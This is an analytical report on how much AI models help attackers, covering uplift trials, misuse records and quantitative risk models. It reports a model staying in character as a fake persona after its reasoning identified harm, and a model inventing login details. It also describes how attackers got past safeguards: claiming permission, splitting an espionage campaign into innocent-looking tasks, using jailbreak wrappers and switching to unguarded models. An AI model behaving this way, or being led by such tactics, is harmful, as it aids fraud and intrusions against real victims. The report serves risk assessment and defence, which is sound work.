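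The study had three groups. The first planned with only a search engine, then revised the plan with the model on another day. The second planned once with only a search engine, and the third planned once with the model. This allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the gain when a model helps someone create a plan from scratch, and they measured it by comparing the third group's plans with all the plans made without the model. Revisionist uplift is the gain when a model helps someone improve an existing plan, and they measured it by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision.

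The distinction matters for small uplift because a person who already has a draft may need only a correction or a missing detail. In at least one domain, the two kinds of help also changed significantly in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have been misleading.

The researchers counted uplift as material if both kinds were statistically significant on the same measure and each was at least 10% of that measure's scale. Only the radiological domain met this test. In the chemical domain, the model improved existing plans on operational matters such as avoiding detection, but didn't improve their science. Specialists rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better even though the uplift wasn't material, so expert-sounding output was again a poor guide to how much the model added. The developers then changed the model's training and content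 filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The measure of revisionist uplift may include gains that didn't come from the model. On the second day, the first group had the model, but it also had four more hours and a fresh look at its own work, and no group revised its plans without the model for comparison. The measure of generative uplift doesn't have this problem, because it compares only first attempts.

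The 10% rule can also miss gains that compound. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and a model raises each chance to 58%. No stage improves by ten percentage points, so none would count as material uplift. The chance that the whole plan works more than doubles, from 3.1% to 6.6%, but that increase is also below the threshold. The study's data would allow this kind of calculation, because graders rated each stage assuming the previous ones had succeeded. They also rated the whole plan, but those ratings are informed guesses, since nobody can ethically carry out the plans.

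### The trials compared

There have also been two small laboratory pilots. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had five people in each group, and its results tended to favor the group with AI. An Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Baseline | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
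| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023 | Internet | Grades for attack plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Internet | Scores on planning tasks | At most mild, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | Control group | Scores on planning tasks | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 (planning) | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Control group | Scores for plans | 2.53 times (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
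| Anthropic, 2025 (laboratory) | 8 | A Claude model | Control group | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | OpenAI's o1 | Internet | Pass or fail on laboratory tasks | Leaned towards the AI group |
| Che and colleagues | 38 | Mid-2025 models | Internet | Steps in hacking tasks | 0.88 more steps (0.16 to 1.71) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Internet | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
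| Hong and colleagues, pooled | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Internet | Success at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Internet | Accuracy on computer tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Unnamed pre-release model | Search engine | Grades for attack plans | Material uplift in one domain of four |

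The estimates in the last column can't be averaged because some measure steps, some grades and some completed tasks. The clearest gains in the recent trials came when people worked on a computer and the researchers scored steps or answers. The only sizeable trial that scored completion of a physical workflow found no gain, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Most participants in the recent trials were novices, so the results provide little evidence about skilled people who need help with one difficult part of a project.

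All the named models in the table date from August 2025 or earlier. As of early November 2026, no independent trial appears to have tested people working with Claude Opus 4.5 or its successors, or with the models that followed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Developers may have tested some of these themselves, and the unnamed model that Gupta and colleagues tested may be one of them. The gap could matter a good deal because, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models in May 2026 scored 55% to 61% on the virology test where novices using 2025 models had scored 28%.

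METR says four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and the whole project cost $1.9 million, comparable to building a major biology benchmark. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers rely on to decide whether to release a model. It also warns that this schedule suits only releases a developer can reverse. If a trial reveals a problem six months after release, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

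## What do records of real misuse show?

Developers, security companies and police have records of people who used models while preparing or committing crimes, evidence that human trials can't provide. The records show what such people ask for and how they combine the answers, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the model made a difference.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein, who work for Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attack techniques under 14 broad tactics. They recorded 13,873 matches, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

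The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the accounts aren't a random sample of attackers, or even of the attackers Anthropic banned. Someone who asked for two or three harmless-looking things would probably have left too little detail to be included, so the study is least informative about small, scattered help.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) wanted help building tools, nearly always malicious software, and 84% used at least one technique for avoiding detection. Far fewer used the model inside somebody's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, removing stolen data and damaging systems together made up 8.7% of the matches.

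The data don't show the reason for this imbalance. Many of the attackers may never have got into a network. Others may have got in but needed no help after that, or got it from another company's model. If getting in was the main obstacle for most of them, better tools for the later stages would have made little difference to how many attacks succeeded.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so attackers weren't simply asking for more kinds of help, but the mix of techniques changed. For example, listing the user accounts on a target's system became 8.9% more common, while tool development became 12% less common. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, because catching more people in the middle of live attacks would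 make the average banned account look more dangerous even if attackers behaved as before.

The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because a modest rise in the average score can put many more accounts above a cut-off. If the risk scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about six points would increase the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

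### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

The ratings come from the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Classical formulas for cyber risk instead multiply their factors, usually as threat × vulnerability × impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if it lacks something it needs.

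Guru and colleagues wanted a score that defenders could use to decide which cases deserve attention, even when one component is absent or unknown. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces working attack code. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplying the components would give a risk of zero, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had produced the code. Someone who has built malware with the model's help but hasn't yet used it would also score zero, even though this is the most useful time to catch them.

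Because the score adds its components, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight. An attacker with 0.6 on all three has a total of 1.8, and so does one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying the components instead gives 0.22 for the first attacker and 0 for the second. Equal totals may be reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, but they would mislead anyone estimating harm, because the chances of getting through each step of an attack multiply. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore doesn't mean that expected harm grew by a factor of 1.7.

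Some of the findings may also result partly from how the score is calculated. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, and the 54 accounts that used the model for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But lateral movement is also one of the most heavily weighted activities in the score. Guru and colleagues did check whether technical skill, which is part of the score, had this problem. After they removed it from the score, skill correlated only weakly with the remaining components (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in them.

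Anthropic selected the cases, designed the score and graded its own model's contribution. It has reasons both to exaggerate the danger, since catching dangerous users reflects well on its safeguards, and to play it down, since its own product helped them. Outsiders can't repeat the grading without the underlying conversations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

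### Orchestration in the GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group scored 100, the maximum, and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more.

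Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. Typical attackers in their data asked for a piece of software and did the rest themselves. In this campaign, an agent carried out successive stages of the attack and used the results of each to decide what to do next. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The operators also divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own and misrepresented the purpose of the work.

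A count of techniques treats an attack as a list, so it misses how the stages are coordinated. When an agent carries the work from one stage to the next, one operator can pursue many targets at once. ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of coordination, and Guru and colleagues want its maintainers to add some.

The score is weak evidence for their explanation, though. A state espionage group that broke into government systems would rate highly for threat and impact even if it had used Claude only to write scripts. One campaign also can't establish a general pattern.

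The figure of 80% to 90% is the share of the work that Claude did. It doesn't measure uplift either, because a state-backed group could have paid people to do much of the same work. According to Anthropic, the group tried to break into about thirty targets and succeeded with a small number of them. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so somebody had to check its results.

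Outside researchers questioned the account as soon as it appeared. Some pointed out that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Others said that attackers had been automating many of these steps with ordinary software for years. In a later article, the certification company AI CERTs still mentions that independent validation is limited. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists technical traces of this kind for several newer campaigns. They can help confirm that an attack took place, but they don't show how much of it a model carried out.

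### Help spread over ordinary requests

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US soldier, died and seven other people had minor injuries. Police later said that he had used ChatGPT in his planning, asking about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given only information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts.

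The driver used the model's answers, but he could probably have found them with a search engine. His years of military experience also made him more capable than most people to begin with. The public record doesn't show that he needed the model for any step of his plan. It may have saved him an evening of searching or made him slightly more confident about going ahead, but nobody can now find out which.

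Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, and their salaries helped fund the regime. The help was spread over several tasks, including writing a convincing CV, preparing good interview answers, and producing working code for the recruitment test and then the job. Honest applicants ask for the same help every day. The harm came from who the applicants were and where the money went, which Claude could not see from a request to fix some code.

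The evidence that the model made a difference is stronger here than in Las Vegas. Anthropic judged that some of the workers couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the model. North Korea had previously trained people for years to do this work, so the model may have removed a bottleneck. But the US government warned employers about the scheme in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so the model can't have made the fraud possible, though it may have let more people take part. Establishing how many more would require figures for the jobs the workers won with and without its help.

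A network of dating apps shows how far such help can scale. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a China-based studio that advertised more than 20 apps as fully human, though Claude played most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

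The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Better information would have helped in most conversations, but not in those few. Monitoring the whole account instead of each message would have revealed thousands of personas under common control.

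Here the model's main contribution was labour. Sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 175 people, each writing one every 30 seconds for eight hours a day without a day off. Romance fraudsters employed staff long before chatbots existed, so the studio could have run a version of this business without Claude, though it would have cost more and probably reached fewer people. A test of whether Claude's messages were more persuasive than a human fraudster's might have found no uplift.

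### Help that passes between people

The person who benefits from a model needn't be the account holder. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* summarises a study of 163 discussion threads from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. The threads contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people, an average of less than 1.4 each. Most people therefore posted only once, so the threads are probably better evidence of opinions than of sustained use.

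Many of the people in the threads started with ordinary chatbots, and some offered others premium access through stolen or resold accounts. Fifty threads concerned products marketed especially to criminals. Many of these were wrappers, which pass a customer's request to a mainstream model with a jailbreak attached. Buyers of a wrapper get little that the mainstream model couldn't provide, but they don't have to find a working jailbreak or open an account in their own name.

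Buyers complained about poor quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Others doubted that generated code was reliable enough for complex attacks, and thought only someone with technical skill could make it work. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who co-wrote the study, expects fraud to benefit sooner than malware because the profits are easier to reach and individuals have less protection than organisations. He also warns that a seller's claim to use AI doesn't show that they do, since they may only be trying to stand out.

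The trade has since grown. Techzine reports that, by Google's count, average prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026. Thieves also break into companies' cloud systems to use the models those companies pay for, and resell the access. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Cheating is common in this trade too. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model and stole the customers' login details.

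Resale also makes records of misuse harder to interpret. When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider's logs attribute the activity to its rightful owner. Anthropic also found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If any of the 832 banned accounts were shared like this, the techniques recorded in one account may come from several people, and their range may exceed what any one of those people could do.

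People pass on finished tools as well as access. In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about an open-source framework, built for security testing, that uses language models to automate several phases of an intrusion. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's warning that the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Once a skilled programmer has built such a tool, anyone can download it. An uplift trial that gave novices only a chatbot would miss this help, because the novices wouldn't have the tool.

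A single operator can also reuse his own work. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes the security company Acronis's investigation of someone who connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools. He used reusable instructions to carry procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. A refusal by one model would probably not have slowed him much, and no single provider would have seen the whole operation.

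### What attackers' own logs add

Coding agents keep a log of the user's requests on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports on many such logs, which researchers at the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers who had failed to protect them. Unlike Anthropic's data, the logs cover products from several developers and include people whom the developers may never have noticed. But careful attackers are again likely to be missing, since they would probably have protected their logs.

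In the logs, attackers mainly used language models to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for software flaws. Safeguards made little difference. Attackers got past them without sophisticated tricks, usually just by claiming to have permission. One model did object to a man running attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after earlier help had given him the tools he needed.

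Biasini also reports that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Novices put together projects that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Skilled attackers got much more out of the models and built complex tools.

This seems to contradict Anthropic, which concluded in September that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Guru and colleagues had likewise found that skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. The findings differ partly because the score reflects how worrying a case is, so a novice who asks for dangerous things can score highly even if the result is poor, whereas Talos looked at what the attackers had built. Selection may also have weakened the correlation in Anthropic's data, because the study included only accounts that showed a good deal of malicious activity, which the least capable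 users may not have managed.

The findings are compatible if models raise everyone's abilities but leave skilled people ahead. A novice who couldn't write malware may now write crude malware, while an expert may go from making one good tool a month to making five. The expert's gain may do more damage, even though the novice's looks more dramatic. Human trials have mostly tested novices, so they don't yet show which gain matters more.

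### Productivity and success

In early 2026, Shane Huntley, chief technology officer of Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, told Financial Express that AI was changing the threat gradually rather than radically. He said attackers were using AI to do research, write phishing messages in more languages and develop malware faster, but he had so far seen no great jump in the overall threat or in attackers' success.

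Attackers who become more productive can do more harm even if their success rate doesn't improve. If an attacker makes ten attempts a month and 5% of them work, he succeeds once every two months on average. If a model lets him make 40 hastier attempts a month, of which 4% work, he succeeds 1.6 times a month and has more than three times as many victims, despite the lower success rate. But Huntley said he had seen no great jump in the threat as a whole, so either attackers weren't yet making enough extra attempts to matter, or defenders were stopping them.

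Google's reports have since described larger changes. In May 2026, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) described attackers as moving from prompting models to letting them act autonomously. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), one suspected criminal used several agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours, and the agents did their own troubleshooting. In the same report, a Chinese espionage group used models to troubleshoot problems during an intrusion. Even so, Financial Express (2026) notes that people remained involved and that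 attackers were still testing many of the techniques.

According to Help Net Security's account of the November edition, Google had for the first time seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws without a person in the loop. AI agents examined newly released security updates, worked out which flaws the updates fixed and attacked systems whose owners hadn't yet installed them. Attackers had always gone after unpatched systems, but now they could do it faster. A company that takes a week to install updates may have been safe enough when attackers needed two weeks to write an exploit, but it isn't when they need a few hours.

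Google also counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI making attackers more successful, but it doesn't prove that. August may have been an unusual month, and defenders who search with AI may be noticing attacks they would once have missed. Some of the extra activity produces no working attacks. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

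In influence operations, extra output has often made little difference. Anthropic found a French advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, most of which attracted hardly any readers. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation whose generated political comments drew little engagement. The operators used misleading calculations in internal reports to make their campaigns look more effective, so their claims of success would have been poor evidence of how much the model had helped.

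The difficulty of reaching an audience, rather than of writing, limited these operations. The Iranian group did better when it invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to existing publications. Almost 100 of the articles were published or syndicated. Among the operations Anthropic studied, the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television.

### The missing comparison

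An incident record shows what someone achieved with a model, but not what they would have achieved without it. Anthropic indirectly acknowledges this problem when it defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It tries to judge uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth. But speed can't be used to measure uplift unless someone knows how fast the operation would have been without AI.

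Investigators use their own judgement to estimate what an attack would have required without a language model. Anthropic describes an activist who, apparently alone, attacked 42 political and related organisations and got into at least 14. It believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be right, since professional investigators have a good idea of how much work an attack takes. But nobody observed the same campaign without a model, and a lone attacker with the same skills and more time might have managed part of it.

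Such estimates can also indicate small uplift. In the same report, Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported region who exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weaker models while planning experiments on a dangerous influenza virus. Anthropic judged that the models had given limited, mostly clerical help because neither could do expert-level biology, although the number of messages alone would have suggested a much larger contribution.

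Comparing attackers who use models with attackers who don't wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled attackers, who succeed 20% and 5% of the time, and models make no difference to either group. If 80% of skilled attackers use a model but only 20% of unskilled ones do, users will succeed 17% of the time and non-users 8%. Models would then appear to more than double an attacker's chance of success. If unskilled attackers were the more frequent users, the comparison would instead underestimate the effect of models and could hide a real one.

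Developers lack even this comparison. They see people who used their models and got caught, and they publish the cases they find most striking. Anthropic calls the cases in its September report notable and novel, not typical. The records leave out people who used a model and gave up, people who used one without being noticed, and people who never used one. More cases of the same kind would show more clearly what attackers do with models, but not how many attackers would have succeeded without them.

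Occasionally a record shows part of what would have happened without a model's help. In one of the Talos logs, a model refused an attacker's request, so he switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. The first model's help would have added very little to that task, since he had a substitute. Developers could look for similar evidence by following what happens after they ban an account. If an operation continues at the same pace with another model, the original model was easy to replace. If the operation stops, the model may have been essential, or the attacker may have stopped because he knew someone was watching.

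## How is the added risk estimated in numbers?

Developers and regulators would most like to know how much extra harm a model causes in a year. Neither human trials, which measure success at chosen tasks, nor incident records, which show what attackers did with a model's help, give that figure. Some researchers try to calculate it by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, their success rate and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. These calculations let AI change any of the factors, whereas Kim and Potluri's casualty score keeps the rate of attempts fixed.

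### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method they adapted from risk assessment in industries such as nuclear power. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

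They begin by choosing nine scenarios from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker type, target and method. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured common, realistic attacks and included only those where they expected AI to give more than negligible help. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is therefore partly a result of how they chose the scenarios.

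The second step is to divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage per success. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, and a tactic counts as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. Dividing a scenario more finely makes each estimate easier, but experts then have to imagine particular routes, so the analysis leaves out real routes nobody thought of.

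Third, the modellers estimate the baseline from police reports, industry surveys and past cases, mostly from years when attackers made little use of AI. An outside expert then reviews the figures. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The cyber paper uses the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The modellers consider uplift trials more comprehensive, but trials are expensive and soon go out of date, while anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model.

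In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark results into uplift. They estimate how likely the attackers would be to get through a given stage if a language model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but no harder. The procedure is a version of Delphi elicitation, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again on their own. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those lowest and highest values.

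Finally, the modellers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box holds the probabilities of an event given the states of the boxes that point to it. Suppose that an attack has two stages, that each succeeds 80% of the time with a strong AI system and 40% with a weak one, and that attackers are equally likely to have either system. Each stage succeeds 60% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance that both succeed. A network with an arrow from the AI system to each stage gives the correct chance, 40%, because it accounts for the fact that an attacker who succeeds at one stage is more likely to have the strong system.

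The network can also include alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. Doubling the chance on one route to 60% raises the combined chance only to 72%, so help with a stage matters less when there is another way through it.

The calculation uses Monte Carlo sampling to combine the experts' ranges. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing likelier values more often, and works out the yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

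### One ransomware scenario

The cyber paper presents one scenario in detail. In it, criminal groups of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt the files and demand a ransom.

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked businesses like these. Surveys suggested that about 40% would both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% would get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

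Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, mainly on the basis of how much work ten people can do. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time. A success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, because only about 30% of victims pay. The yearly loss is therefore

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million

As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that multiplying the factors gives a total of the right order of magnitude. It can't confirm the individual factors, since twice as many groups making half as many attempts would give the same total.

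For attacks aided by AI, Murray and colleagues considered two levels of AI ability. One is roughly that of the best systems in October 2025, and the other is that of a system able to solve every task in both benchmarks. Five simulated experts supplied the figures, each one the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile. The table uses the most likely value of each factor. Its success rates with AI are the product of the published values for each stage, and its damage figures combine ransom and recovery costs.

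| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success per attempt | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The bottom row shows how moderate changes multiply, but it isn't a forecast. Murray and colleagues say that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound. Their Monte Carlo simulation gives very different results from the same estimates. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million, and the middle 90% of results run from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely loss is $196 million, and the same range runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

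The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million come from different calculations, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI made no difference. Most random combinations contain at least one low value, which pulls the product down, while a few contain several high values and produce very large losses. The most likely product is therefore well below the product of the most likely values. Murray and colleagues instead compare averages from simulations of the baseline and the AI case, and find that AI increases the risk in this scenario.

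### Where the increase comes from

When factors multiply, their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. A factor's share of the increase is

ln(factor with AI ÷ factor without) ÷ ln(total with AI ÷ total without)

By this method, the success rate accounts for about 45% of the increase in the last column of the table, the number of groups for 33%, the number of attempts for 13% and the damage for 9%. With the AI of October 2025, the success rate accounts for nearly 60%. These shares depend on the most likely values, so they are only rough.

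Murray and colleagues applied the same principle to all nine scenarios, using averages. None of the four factors was the largest in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of detection and the lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Amateur phishing had the largest overall increase in risk with the AI of October 2025, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

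Five stages accounted for most of the gains in success rate: getting in, running malicious code, obtaining higher privileges, moving between computers and causing the final damage. The ranking of these stages varied a good deal, and in some scenarios AI appeared to lower the chance of getting in. These are estimates of how much AI could help, and few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had actually used its models to move between computers.

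In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell with the AI available in October 2025. The simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable tools would slow attackers down. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

The formula (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6 converts a range into an average, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely. Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. The average is 13.5. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of 8 to 15, the average falls to 11.2. The estimated risk then drops by 17%, even though the estimator expected more attackers.

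### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. They estimated much larger total increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, differed more, with the simulated experts' figures up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, so disagreement over a few factors can account for most of the gap in the total.

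Nobody knows yet which group is more accurate. Murray and colleagues suspect the simulated experts underestimate the total. Their estimates varied less than the humans' did, possibly because five profiles of one language model don't give independent opinions. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

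The human experts' answers also had faults. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's should have been less certain and given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38.

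Human experts estimated uplift for only this scenario, because each of them had to make 50 estimates per round. The results for the other eight scenarios are based on answers from simulated experts, which one human specialist checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic

Ransomware attacks are common enough to provide some data for a baseline, but no individual or very small group has ever deliberately caused an epidemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) nevertheless estimates the chance that, in a given year, a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

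Righetti starts with the number of people at different levels of education. He then estimates what share could make a dangerous virus without being stopped, how many of those would try in a year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic and how many people would die. For the case with AI, he supposes that in tests of future systems, a further 10% of science graduates become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and specialists judge attack plans written with AI to be satisfactory.

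| Estimate (90% range) | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 11 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 7 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 7 |

The chance of an epidemic grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attack. He estimates about 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people with doctorates in laboratory biology. For capable science graduates, he estimates 0.03 per million without AI and 0.06 with it.

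The estimate depends heavily on that doubling. If AI made more people capable without making any of them more likely to try, the yearly chance would be closer to 0.6% than 1.0%, based on the rounded figures in Righetti's summary.

Another important assumption is that only 1% of science graduates could do the work without AI. An increase of ten percentage points then multiplies the number of capable graduates by eleven. If 5% could already do it, the same increase would only triple the number. But it would still add 2 million capable people to a population of 20 million graduates, so the estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year would stay about the same.

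The largest laboratory trial so far found no rise in the share of novices who completed its core tasks, but it used models from mid-2025 and a harmless stand-in for the real work.

Six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are fairly close to his, but the reviewers had already seen his analysis, and people's guesses tend to stay near a number they have just seen.

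Righetti's scenario excludes states and larger groups, so it covers only part of the biological risk. It also assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards. He estimates that expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped people find new dangerous viruses.

### Weak points in the method

A benchmark score may be a poor guide to an attacker's performance. The scenario with the largest increase is phishing, but neither cyber benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they conceded that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. An attacker may also get less out of a model than its score suggests. In one trial, novices who used models to answer biology questions often did worse than the models alone.

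Consulting more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, the experts provide as much information as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r] independent ones. Nine experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide only as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Murray and colleagues draw all the factors in each simulation from a single expert, which keeps disagreements visible in the spread of results but can't reveal an error that all the experts share.

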